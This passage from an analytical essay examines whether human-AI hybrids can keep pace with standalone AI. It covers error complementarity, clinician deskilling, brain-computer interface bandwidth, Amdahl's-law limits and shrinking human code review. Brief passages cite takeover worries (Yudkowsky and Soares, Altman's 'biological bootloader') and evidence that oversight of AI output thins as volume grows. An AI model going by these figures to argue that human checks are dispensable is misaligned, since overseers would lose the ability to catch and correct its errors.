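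In an example from Donahue and colleagues, patients get a severity score from 0 to 5, on which doctors are off by 0.75 on average and an algorithm by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient, and the team gives three-quarters of the weight to whichever partner is better on that type. If the doctors' errors on the two types are 1 and 0.5 and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, the team is off by 0.53 on average, which is worse than the algorithm alone. If the errors are more uneven but have the same averages, at 1.15 and 0.35 for the doctors and 0.2 and 0.8 for the algorithm, the team is off by 0.45 and beats both. However, the second type of patient was better off with doctors alone (0.35) than with the team (0.46). Donahue and colleagues prove that when a team beats both of its members, some group is always worse off in this way.

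Their assumption excludes one real benefit of averaging two estimates, because unrelated errors partly cancel. Suppose an AI is typically off by 1 unit and a person by 2. The best weighted average gives the person's estimate a fifth of the weight and is typically off by 0.89. If she is typically off by 10 units, her estimate gets 1 per cent of the weight and reduces the error by about half a per cent. In theory, a weaker partner with unrelated errors always helps, but as her errors grow, the gain soon becomes too small to justify the effort. The benefit also shrinks as her errors become more correlated with the AI's, and in the first example it disappears once the correlation reaches 0.5.

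Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how similar people's and machines' errors are in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks label the same distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs, accounting for each partner's confidence. The correlation between a person and a machine was around 0.4, compared with around 0.7 between two people or two machines.

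Steyvers and colleagues count a hybrid as successful only if it beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This is a good test because the alternative to hiring a person is often to run a second AI. A person who is less accurate than the machine could still provide a better second opinion than another machine, but only within a "relatively narrow band" of accuracy. If the machines are right 90 per cent of the time, the paper's formula and estimated correlations imply that the person has to be right about 70 per cent of the time to be more useful than a second machine. If the person's errors were completely unrelated to the machine's, about 36 per cent would be enough.

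This is close to a best case for hybrids, because a formula combined the answers, so nobody had to decide whom to believe. The networks also learned from labelled photographs, whereas language models learn from human writing and may share more human mistakes, which would narrow the band.

Amin and colleagues give an example of how valuable independent evidence can be. In it, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both do, and their errors are independent, it is 83 per cent, which might be high enough to justify a risky treatment that one flag could not.

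They then suppose that the person treats the AI's advice as independent when it isn't, like a doctor who adds a test result to a recommendation that already took it into account. What happens as AI improves depends on how much of its evidence the person already has:

- With little overlap, the pair does best until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, a better one makes the pair the best option, and a still better one should work alone.
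- With heavy overlap, the best choice goes straight from the person alone to the AI alone.

In this model, some fields never have a cyborg period, and every field ends with the AI working alone unless people get better at using it. This result depends on the strong assumption that people will make the same kind of mistake indefinitely.

Using AI can also make a person's errors less independent of the AI's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) therefore measures the person's accuracy separately on cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong. Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and a person working alone is right on 80 per cent of both kinds of case. If working with the AI raises her accuracy to 85 per cent on the cases it gets right but lowers it to 35 per cent on the cases it gets wrong, her overall accuracy is still 80 per cent. A study that reported only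 overall accuracy would miss the drop on the cases the AI gets wrong.

### Contributions that do not depend on accuracy

People may still be needed in a decision for reasons other than their judgment. They may have private information, be physically present, hold legal authority or be the ones whose wishes count. Much stronger AI would affect each of these reasons differently.

A doctor who has talked to a patient and watched her walk into the room knows things that aren't in the records. Amin and colleagues model such observations as evidence the AI can't access, but add that new sensors or new kinds of data could change that. A stronger AI would probably also be better at asking for the information it lacks, and the person would then supply facts without taking part in the decision. The information likely to stay inaccessible to AI longest is what people can't put into words or would tell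 only another person.

A human with worse judgement than the AI can still help by doing physical work. Better software can't steer an endoscope or repair a pump without a machine to do it, so people will be needed for such tasks until robots can do them. But a technician who follows an AI's instructions step by step adds little to the thinking, so she may be indispensable without making the hybrid any more intelligent than the AI.

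People could keep their legal authority however capable AI becomes, because being good at medicine doesn't give a system the right to sign a prescription. Legislators could give AI that right, though, and they would have a reason to if evidence showed that human sign-off made results worse. Having the authority also doesn't guarantee that a person takes part in the decision, since someone who signs everything unread may still satisfy the law.

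Deciding what is wanted seems the most durable of the four. An AI might predict very accurately whether a patient would choose a longer life or a more mobile one, but the prediction is right only if it matches her choice. If she can state her wishes fully at the start, the AI can do the rest alone. Her continued involvement matters when she discovers what she wants by seeing the options, as when an architect's client realises she needs a quiet room only after rejecting three designs. Stronger AI could shorten this process by predicting what the client would reject, though she might reasonably want to go through it anyway.

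### How the terms change over time

The person's two rates can change as the AI's accuracy rises. Her rescue rate may fall if the AI's remaining errors are subtle, and her rate of wrong overrides may fall if she learns when to trust the AI. In the earlier example, halving wrong overrides from 3 to 1.5 per cent would raise the tipping point from an AI accuracy of 94.3 per cent to 97.1 per cent.

There is some evidence that working with AI is a skill of its own. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data on 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI, and report that GPT-4o raised their scores by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8b by 23. They call this synergy, but they compare people using AI with people working alone, so the result shows only augmentation. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026)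 criticises such comparisons in general because they can't distinguish an AI that adds to a person's work from one that replaces it.

How well people worked with AI was distinct from how well they worked alone. People who were better at working out what others know and don't know did better with AI, but not by themselves. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that training would help, but it fits the argument in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that one-off experiments underestimate what practised teams could do.

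People may also lose skill by relying on AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

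This was not a randomised trial, so a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain part or all of the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of AI-assisted colonoscopy, concludes only that loss of skill "may indeed occur".

By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better in independent colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so it is weaker evidence than the Polish study. Both findings could still be true, because beginners may learn what to look for when the AI points it out, while experts who already know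 may stop looking so hard.

Neither study measured how often doctors catch an AI's mistakes, which is what the override condition depends on. As a rough guide, the detection rate in the Polish study fell by about a fifth. If the rescue rate in the earlier example fell by the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.4, the tipping point would move from an AI accuracy of 94.3 per cent to about 93 per cent. Years of reliance might erode skill more than three months did, but on these figures improvements in AI would end the human partner's usefulness well before loss of skill did.

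## Could a brain-computer interface let people keep up?

In the experiments so far, people mostly communicated with AI through a keyboard and screen. Supporters of brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) think this is a major limit on hybrids. They argue that people think much faster than they can type, so a direct link between brain and computer would let them contribute far more.

Elon Musk co-founded the BCI company Neuralink in 2016 for roughly this reason. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes his explanation from 2018: "we have a bandwidth problem. You just can't communicate through your fingers." In Tim Urban's 2017 Wait But Why essay on Neuralink, Musk complains that speech and typing force people to compress their ideas into a slow stream of words, which the listener then has to unpack. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) quotes his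 prediction that, with a fast enough link, the AI "wouldn't be 'other'" to its user. It would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion and drives.

OpenAI made a milder case in January 2026, when it invested in Merge Labs, a BCI start-up. *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) argues that technology becomes more useful each time people get a more direct way to express what they want, and that BCIs are the next such step. Merge Labs aims for "much higher bandwidth" than existing devices, though OpenAI gives no figure. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of the start-up's prospects, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Merge Labs.

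The argument works only if engineers can build a much faster link and if people have much more to communicate than their fingers and voices can carry. The second condition is more doubtful, though it gets less attention.

### Reading from the brain

Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes, which a nearby electrode can detect. Vance's *The Merge* describes the case of Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in a 2016 accident and received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. The implant sends its recordings to a computer wirelessly.

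A machine-learning model called a decoder then turns the spikes into a guess about what the person is trying to do. To train it, researchers ask the person to attempt known actions, such as moving a hand towards a target on the screen, so that each stretch of brain activity is labelled with the intended action. The trained decoder can then interpret new activity. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French-language dossier on the company's announcements, reports that participants begin by trying to move a hand, but within a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

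Speech implants work in a similar way. The electrodes record brain activity as a person tries to speak, the decoder estimates the sounds she is attempting, and a language model picks the most likely words. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), one difficulty for the decoder is separating what she wants to say from words she is silently reading, imagining or deliberately holding back.

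"Bandwidth" can therefore mean several things. An implant may record an enormous volume of data from thousands of electrodes, but only a small part of it helps the decoder, and an even smaller part becomes a message that the person meant to send. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who heads the implant maker Paradromics, compares this to a speed camera, which needs a high-resolution image to read a number plate that takes only a few bytes to transmit. Similarly, adding electrodes can make decoding more accurate without increasing how much the person has to say.

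### Writing to the brain

A device writes signals to the brain by stimulating neurons so that they fire, usually with small electrical currents. Doctors already use such devices to treat some illnesses. Jiang's examples are implants that detect and interrupt epileptic seizures, and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. These treatments change how a brain circuit behaves, but they don't give the patient any information.

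Conveying information to the brain is much harder. The best results are for simple sensations. In one experiment that Jiang cites, stimulating the brain to produce a sense of touch improved a person's control of a robotic arm. Restoring vision has been more difficult. Zheng and Meister report that the companies behind an earlier generation of retinal implants went out of business, leaving patients who were still legally blind with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Angle, whose company wants to restore sight eventually, agrees that a spoken description of the scene is probably more useful to a blind person than an implant that produces 100 tiny flashes of light.

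Neuralink's trials are also further along in reading from the brain than in writing to it. Its *Clinical Trials* page lists active human trials of device control and speech, both of which read from the brain. The vision trial, which would write to the brain, is still "upcoming", and the milestone listed so far is an implant in a blind cat called Kaya. Implants can already turn brain activity into whole sentences, but they can send back only simple sensations, such as a touch or a flash of light.

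### How fast are the links?

Bits per second provide a common scale for comparing these devices with ordinary reading and typing. English text carries about one bit per character, because context makes most letters easy to predict. With five characters to a word, Zheng and Meister's method amounts to dividing words per minute by 12 to get bits per second. An expert typist at 120 words a minute produces 10 bits a second. A speech implant reported in 2023 decoded up to 62 words a minute, or roughly five bits a second (six if the space between words counts).

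Most of the figures below come from Zheng and Meister. Zimmer (2024), in the *New York Times*, gives the average typing speed, and Tesla Mag relays the figures Neuralink published in January 2026. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) tested a device that needs no surgery.

| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |
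| English narration at a comfortable pace (160 words a minute) | 13 |
| Expert typing (120 words a minute) | 10 |
| Average typing (51 words a minute) | 4 |
| Handwriting implant, 2021 (90 characters a minute) | 1.5 |
| Speech implant, 2023 (up to 62 words a minute) | 5 |
| Neuralink typing, 2026 (up to 40 words a minute) | 3 |
| Neuralink cursor control, 2026 | 8–10 for several users, over 10 for one |
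| Ordinary mouse | 5–10, depending on the test |
| Cursor control without surgery, 2026 | 0.3–0.5 |

These numbers are only roughly comparable. The two figures for speech differ threefold because the methods and speaking paces differed. Cursor tests measure how quickly and accurately people hit targets, not how much information a text contains, and the results depend on the test's design. Neuralink says that able-bodied people average 8–10 bits a second with a mouse, while the 2026 comparison measured about 5–6. Neuralink's result is therefore useful mainly for showing that some paralysed users can match an ordinary mouse on the company's test. The company also chose which results to publish, and its typing figure is a maximum.

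These devices make an enormous difference to someone who can't move or speak, but a healthy person would gain very little from them. The 2023 speech implant was slightly faster than an average typist, before allowing for its errors, but a healthy person can already dictate to a computer at more than twice that speed. The device that doesn't require surgery was more than ten times slower than a mouse.

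Progress has been fast. The speech implant of 2023 had more than three times the throughput of the handwriting implant of 2021. But both devices decode attempted movements, and a decoder that works this way can't produce words faster than the person attempts them. To go well beyond the speed of speech, a BCI would have to read something other than attempted movement.

### Is there a faster stream of thought to read?

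Zheng and Meister argue that a brain-computer interface probably wouldn't let people keep up. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, but that people act on only about ten. Meister explained the smaller figure to The Transmitter by asking how many different strings of letters a typist could produce in the next second. The answer is about 1,000, and choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

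A typist's fingers might be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister also look at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, so he absorbed 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. Competitors typically spend about as long studying the cube as solving it. If their hands were the bottleneck, studying should be much quicker than solving.

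Memory contests give similar results. A shuffled pack of cards contains about 226 bits, and a record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, which is about 18 bits a second. Another champion memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, at about 5 bits a second. Zheng and Meister conclude that Musk would communicate with his computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes he had, and "could just use a telephone". They think people feel their inner life is much richer than this because they mistake all the thoughts they could have next for thoughts they are having at once.

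Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who did not work on the paper, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. Other responses have been more critical:

- Britton Sauerbrei, also a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thinks that including unconscious processes, such as walking, could give much higher rates, as Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports.
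- Angle accepts a limit of 10–50 bits a second for decisions but denies that this makes faster BCIs pointless. He imagines a fairground game in which players throw a basketball into the left hoop when they see a cat and the right hoop when they see a dog. Each decision is worth one bit, but making the shot takes far more information, and a player who could only say "left" or "right" would miss the whole experience.
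- Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings.

Sauerbrei and Angle make a good case for building better artificial limbs and eyes, but it doesn't support the claim that BCIs would make people intellectually competitive with AI. Controlling a leg takes many bits, but those bits wouldn't help anyone design a drug. Angle sells implants, yet he concedes that if the estimate is right, the body is not what limits the mind, and the best candidate for replacement may be "our thinking".

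Jiang still doubts that a hidden stream could be many times faster than behaviour. This is the objection most relevant to hybrids, and only experiments can settle it. As mammals evolved, brain volume grew several thousandfold, but the timing of brain rhythms hardly changed. One possible reason is that brains evolved to control muscles, which work at similar speeds in all mammals. A brain that planned much faster than its body could act would have gained little from the extra speed.

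The figure of 10 bits a second is rough, since Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 for memorising digits to 50 for recognising objects. If the true limit is 50, a perfect link could make an average typist about twelve times faster, but speaking and reading already provide most of that gain without surgery. A BCI would have to draw on a source of conscious thought that nobody has yet measured to achieve the thousandfold gains that the word "merge" suggests.

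### Would a faster link make a better hybrid?

Even a large gain in throughput might not improve a hybrid's results much, because communication is only part of the work. Suppose a programmer who directs AI agents spends 20 per cent of her time giving instructions and 80 per cent reading results and deciding what to do next. If a BCI made giving instructions instantaneous, she could do 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25, times as much work. To gain more, she would have to read or decide faster too.

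The medical trials in earlier sections also suggest that the speed of the connection between people and AI was not the main problem. The kidney specialists who saw GPT-5's suggestions needed only to accept or reject them, which takes about one bit of information. They still ignored about half of its useful corrections, and a faster connection would not have changed those decisions.

BCIs might help more by conveying what people fail to say. In the *ChatBench* experiment, people often got wrong answers from a capable chatbot because they had left out something important. Bashkansky, who left OpenAI in July 2026 to join the BCI start-up Conduit, imagines using its headband at work in 2027. She looks at a graph made by an AI agent and is confused by the labels. The headband detects this, and Conduit's model writes the agent a request to fix them. If this worked, the AI would get information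 that users don't usually bother to type, whatever the limit on conscious thought.

Jiang agrees that better recordings could reveal attention, fatigue, surprise and half-formed intentions. But people have many thoughts that they would reject, and Jiang argues that a signal becomes a person's own message only when she recognises and confirms it. Confirming takes time, which the system in Bashkansky's example saves by sending the requests automatically. This seems reasonable for relabelling a graph, since the user can see the result and change it back, but it would be a bad trade for sending money or publishing a document. The more decisions the software infers without checking with the user, the closer the arrangement gets to a standalone AI with very good data about one person.

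### Where the field stands in late 2026

Will Biederman, who founded a rival BCI company, estimates that implants have reached "only around one hundred people" (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’: Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M*). A sizeable share of them are in Neuralink's trials, which had 21 participants in January 2026 and were open in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. By late November, Neuralink had more than 30 participants.

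On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it to start a pivotal trial, the late stage at which a company gathers the evidence it needs to seek approval. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reports that the trial will involve people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses them. Neuralink has not announced the trial's size or length (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*), and the implant remains experimental. China's regulator has already approved one implanted BCI, made by Neuracle (博睿康), as Qian (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

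Safety matters more for healthy users, who have much less to gain. Some threads in Arbaugh's implant pulled back from his brain after surgery. Neuralink says it has since made changes that improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that it has recorded no serious adverse events caused by the device. These are the company's own claims about a small group.

Neuralink is also exploring less damaging materials. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which neurons grown outside the body are laid on the surface of the brain and grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read the new neurons, and light would write to them. This could avoid displacing brain tissue, as every thread does, but a patent doesn't show that a device works.

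Merge Labs wants to avoid putting anything into brain tissue. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts the company's first funding round at $250 million to $252 million. Merge Labs plans to "connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes" and to send and receive information with ultrasound, which reaches deeper into the brain than surface electrodes can. Existing ultrasound imaging tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, which occur a second or more after neurons fire, making it poorly suited to fast communication. The molecules are presumably meant to provide a more direct signal, but Merge Labs has not yet shown that they can do so in people.

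Conduit avoids surgery by recording brain activity from outside the head while people write, and it trains models to predict the text from those recordings. Bashkansky expects thought to be the main way people communicate with AI within "a couple years". She forecasts that by 2030 AI companies will train their models to take Conduit's signals directly, and that by 2035 BCIs will also write to the brain and speed up thinking. She calls these scenarios optimistic but highly plausible, though she works for Conduit, which hopes to bring them about.

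Other company forecasts deserve the same caution. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Elon Musk* that on the last day of 2025, Musk said Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" in 2026 and make its surgery almost entirely automated. Whether or not production has increased since, Neuralink added only about ten participants between its January and November counts. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported in January 2026 that Neuralink plans to start implanting its device in healthy people by 2030, and that a commercial product from Merge Labs could take years or even decades.

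PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion in funding and commitments across 31 companies, including $1.24 billion for Neuralink. But none of these companies has published evidence that a BCI makes a healthy person better at intellectual work than the same person would be with a keyboard, a microphone and a screen. So far, the implants have gone to people with serious disabilities. Biederman's company, Bridge Neurotech, is recruiting healthy adults for an ultrasound study, but only to measure their brain activity while they do simple tasks.

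### Could a BCI load knowledge directly?

The most ambitious hope for BCIs is that they could put knowledge into the brain faster than reading does. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom objected that people's eyes already give them a very fast input channel, and that a large area of the brain specialises in interpreting what they see. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at up to 100 million bits a second, around two million times the rate at which people read. The slow part is understanding the data once it has arrived, so sending a difficult textbook to a student's brain faster would not make it easier to understand.

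Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, develop the objection in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a BCI would beat reading only if it connected new knowledge with a person's existing thoughts, skills and unstated beliefs. Nobody knows the brain's "data format" for any of these. Bostrom adds that each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so a method that worked for one person might not work for another.

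Jiang makes a related argument about physical skills. Copying the brain activity of an expert pianist into a beginner wouldn't make the beginner an expert, because the activity fits the expert's hands, muscles and senses. A BCI might speed up practice by giving better feedback, but the learner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas could be written directly into the brain.

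Bashkansky in effect replies that engineers may not need to understand the format. Speech recognition and language models improved mostly because researchers trained them on more data with more computing, and much less because anyone worked out a better theory of language, a pattern researchers call the "bitter lesson". Conduit hopes that the same approach will work for brain signals. Bashkansky reports that the similarity in meaning between predicted and actual text, as measured by a model, rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data. She argues that the predictions don't have to be perfect, because a language model given the context can fill in the gaps, much as a navigation app uses a map to correct a noisy GPS signal.

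The reply is largely right about reading from the brain. Speech and cursor decoders already work without a complete theory of how the brain represents words or movements. Jiang also cites research in which a decoder used recordings from outside the skull to reconstruct the rough meaning of language that people heard or imagined.

Conduit's own evidence is much weaker. Bashkansky gives no scores or error rates, and is deliberately vague about the hardware. A straight line on a logarithmic scale also means that each further gain of the same size takes far more data. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours of recordings raised the score by 0.1, the next 0.1 would take 90,000 more hours, and the one after that 900,000. A language model that knows what someone is working on can often guess what she will write without any brain signal. To show that the headband helps, Conduit would have to compare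 its predictions with those of the same model given the same context and somebody else's brain data.

The reply doesn't carry over easily to writing to the brain. A decoder learns from pairs of brain activity and text, and researchers can collect thousands of hours of this data as people type. To learn how to write a fact into the brain, a system would need examples of stimulation that left someone knowing that fact, and there are none to start from. Researchers could try different patterns of stimulation and test what people had learned, but each trial would be slow, probably invasive, and risky in ways that recording isn't. Bashkansky expects a good reading model to greatly reduce the data needed for writing. It might, since a model of what a thought looks like in one person's brain would at least provide a target. But a system that recognises the activity accompanying an idea can't necessarily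 produce it, and producing it for a moment wouldn't necessarily make someone understand and remember the idea.

Yudkowsky and Soares also raise a problem of timing. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built to compete with the Model T car in 1908. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but nobody could have built one before cars were common. They also worry that if scientists began to understand how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use the discovery before biologists could finish their work. They still favour enhancing people, hoping that smarter people could help humanity avoid disaster.

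The comparison assumes that AI will keep improving quickly. If governments or companies slowed its progress, BCIs would have more time to catch up, but people would still be slower than machines. StarCraft tournaments already limit AI players to a human rate of action to make matches fair. A BCI could remove the delay between a person's decision and the machine's response, but if the machine has to wait for her decision at every step, the hybrid can go no faster than she can decide.

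## Would hybrids outcompete standalone AI?

A hybrid can lose time waiting for its human member and still beat standalone AI, as long as her decisions are worth the wait.

### What people expect

Sam Altman made the best-known case for joining with AI in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He argued that people will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first, and that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He therefore thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", because it would put everyone on one team whose members cared about each other. Otherwise, people might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do.)

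Altman wrote that a merge could mean electrodes in the brain or just becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He said it had already begun, because phones and social media were steering what people did and felt.

This argument suggests that merging would be good, but it doesn't show that merged people would outcompete standalone AI. Merging with one AI system might remove the conflict with that system, but anyone who can build an AI for merging can probably also build one that works alone. To prevent the conflict Altman feared, merged people would have to stay ahead of every standalone AI or stop others from building any.

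Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Humanity's Next Leap* imagines each person as the chief executive of ten AI workers, then 100, then 1,000. It argues that augmenting human brains is probably the only way to keep up with the resulting "flood of information, invention, and complexity". Much human skill is tacit, meaning that people can't fully write it down, and the essay suggests that a closer link between people and AI systems might let the systems use it. The essay leaves open whether any of this would be enough to keep pace.

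Yudkowsky and Soares think hybrids would not outcompete standalone AI. They compare hybrids to cyborg horses, which would have arrived too late to compete with the Model T. That argument is mostly about timing, but another on the *If Anyone Builds It* website is not. If an implant let someone control ten computers at once by thought, they argue, an AI could do the same thing ten thousand times faster while controlling a million computers.

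The comparison with horses is a little unfair to people, because horses don't help cars run, whereas people still help the AI systems they work with. Those people are more like drivers, whom cars have needed for over a century. This isn't entirely reassuring, because a self-driving car doesn't need a driver, and a passenger who only chooses the destination isn't part of a hybrid.

The idea of cyborg periods suggests that hybrids might outcompete standalone AI in some fields at some times. Each field starts in a human period, when people clearly outperform AI. It may then pass through a cyborg period to an AI period, when people contribute almost nothing or make the results worse. Fields go through these periods at different times. Chess has probably reached its AI period, at least when moves have to be quick, while leading a company may still be in its human period. Some fields might skip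 the cyborg period, and others might never leave it.

One way to tell which period a field is in is to ask how someone would split a $1,000 project budget between people and AI. Nearly all of it would go to people in the human period, and to AI in the AI period. If AI research reached its AI period before other fields did, progress might speed up so much that those fields had only a brief cyborg period.

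### The speed limit

Suppose a person has to do a share h of a job, measured by how long the work takes people without AI, and AI does the rest s times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of:

1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its own code reviews as a textbook case. Claude was writing code so fast that human review had become the constraint.

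A project might take people 1,000 hours without AI. If a person has to do 10 per cent of it and AI does the rest 100 times faster, the person's part takes 100 hours and the AI's part takes 9. The hybrid finishes in 109 hours, about nine times faster than people alone. An AI that could do the whole project at the same speed, without a human, would finish in 10 hours.

Faster AI speeds up this hybrid very little. If the AI becomes 1,000 times faster than people, the hybrid needs 100.9 hours and the standalone AI needs one. The hybrid can never be more than 1/h, or ten, times faster than people alone, where h is the human share of the work. If the AI were 100 times faster than people, the hybrid would have to cut the human share to about 1 per cent to reach even half the standalone AI's speed, and it would have to keep cutting as AI improved. In Hyperdimensional's example of a chief executive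 with 1,000 AI workers, she would have 29 seconds for each of them in an eight-hour day.

The formula assumes that the person and the AI take turns. If the AI could keep working while she did, the hybrid would save at most 9 hours. Dividing her 100 hours of work among ten people could save much more, but only if they could make their decisions separately.

More importantly, the formula omits delays that affect both hybrids and standalone AI. If the project also includes a 2,000-hour laboratory experiment, the hybrid needs 2,109 hours and its rival 2,010, a difference of only 5 per cent. Hybrids therefore have the best chance of competing where most of the time is spent waiting for experiments, courts or customers, and the worst chance where the whole job is done on a computer.

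Supporters of hybrids can also reply that speed is no advantage if someone has to redo the work. In the original example, involving a person adds 99 hours. Suppose one in five standalone projects fails and each failure takes 600 hours to fix, for an average loss of 120 hours per project. A person who prevented nine in ten of those failures would save an average of 108 hours per project, 9 more than she adds.

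*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested what happens when reviewers trust an AI too much. The reviewers checked briefings for a client, and the AI that drafted them made mistakes 30 per cent of the time. When the experimenters told reviewers that the rate was only 3 per cent, they didn't look up a single figure in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of briefings. When reviewers knew the true rate, no wrong figures got through. Trusting the AI too much saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but it added an average of 135 minutes of work later, assuming, as the experimenters did, that each error took 600 minutes to deal with.

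The reviewers were apparently AI models following prompts, so the experiment shows that checking helps but doesn't test human checkers. The reply in general has the same problem, because a second AI might catch many of the errors in seconds.

The reply also gets weaker as AI improves. If the drafting AI really had made mistakes only 3 per cent of the time, and proportionally fewer errors had got through, skipping the checks would have saved 21 minutes and lost about 14.

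*Counting the Bandages* also gives a rule for deciding when to stop reviewing a type of task. A company that can tolerate an error rate of q should see about 3/q audits with no mistakes before it stops. For an error rate of one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 clean audits. It might collect these within weeks for a routine task, but never for a task that comes up twice a year. By this standard, people would stay involved longest in rare decisions.

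### Evidence from software

Software development is a good field for studying the speed limit, because AI now writes much of the code and detailed records show what happens to it afterwards.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. It reached its target after about ten months, by which time it attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI.

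Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The company responded mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, reviewers still commented on about two-thirds more of them than before, but the number without a human reviewer's comment roughly quadrupled.

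So a hybrid that reaches the speed limit can respond by reducing h, and doing so has not obviously harmed this company. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. He and his colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems, which may take longer to appear. Reviewers also approved about half of all pull requests without comment. If they did so without reading them, human review added nothing to those changes.

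Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effects further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unsupervised. The effect shrinks at every step from writing code to publishing software:

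| Stage | Output with AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with effort from people, AI or both. They estimate that the two inputs are poor substitutes (an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25), so a large supply of code can't make up for a shortage of people to review and organise it. If effort at a stage stays fixed while the supply of code becomes unlimited, the model implies that output rises by a factor of at most:

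(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on its supply. If 1 per cent more code raises output by 0.9 per cent, θ is 0.9, and even unlimited code would multiply the stage's output by only about 2.2. The calculation leaves out the time developers save on coding, which they could spend on later stages to raise this limit.

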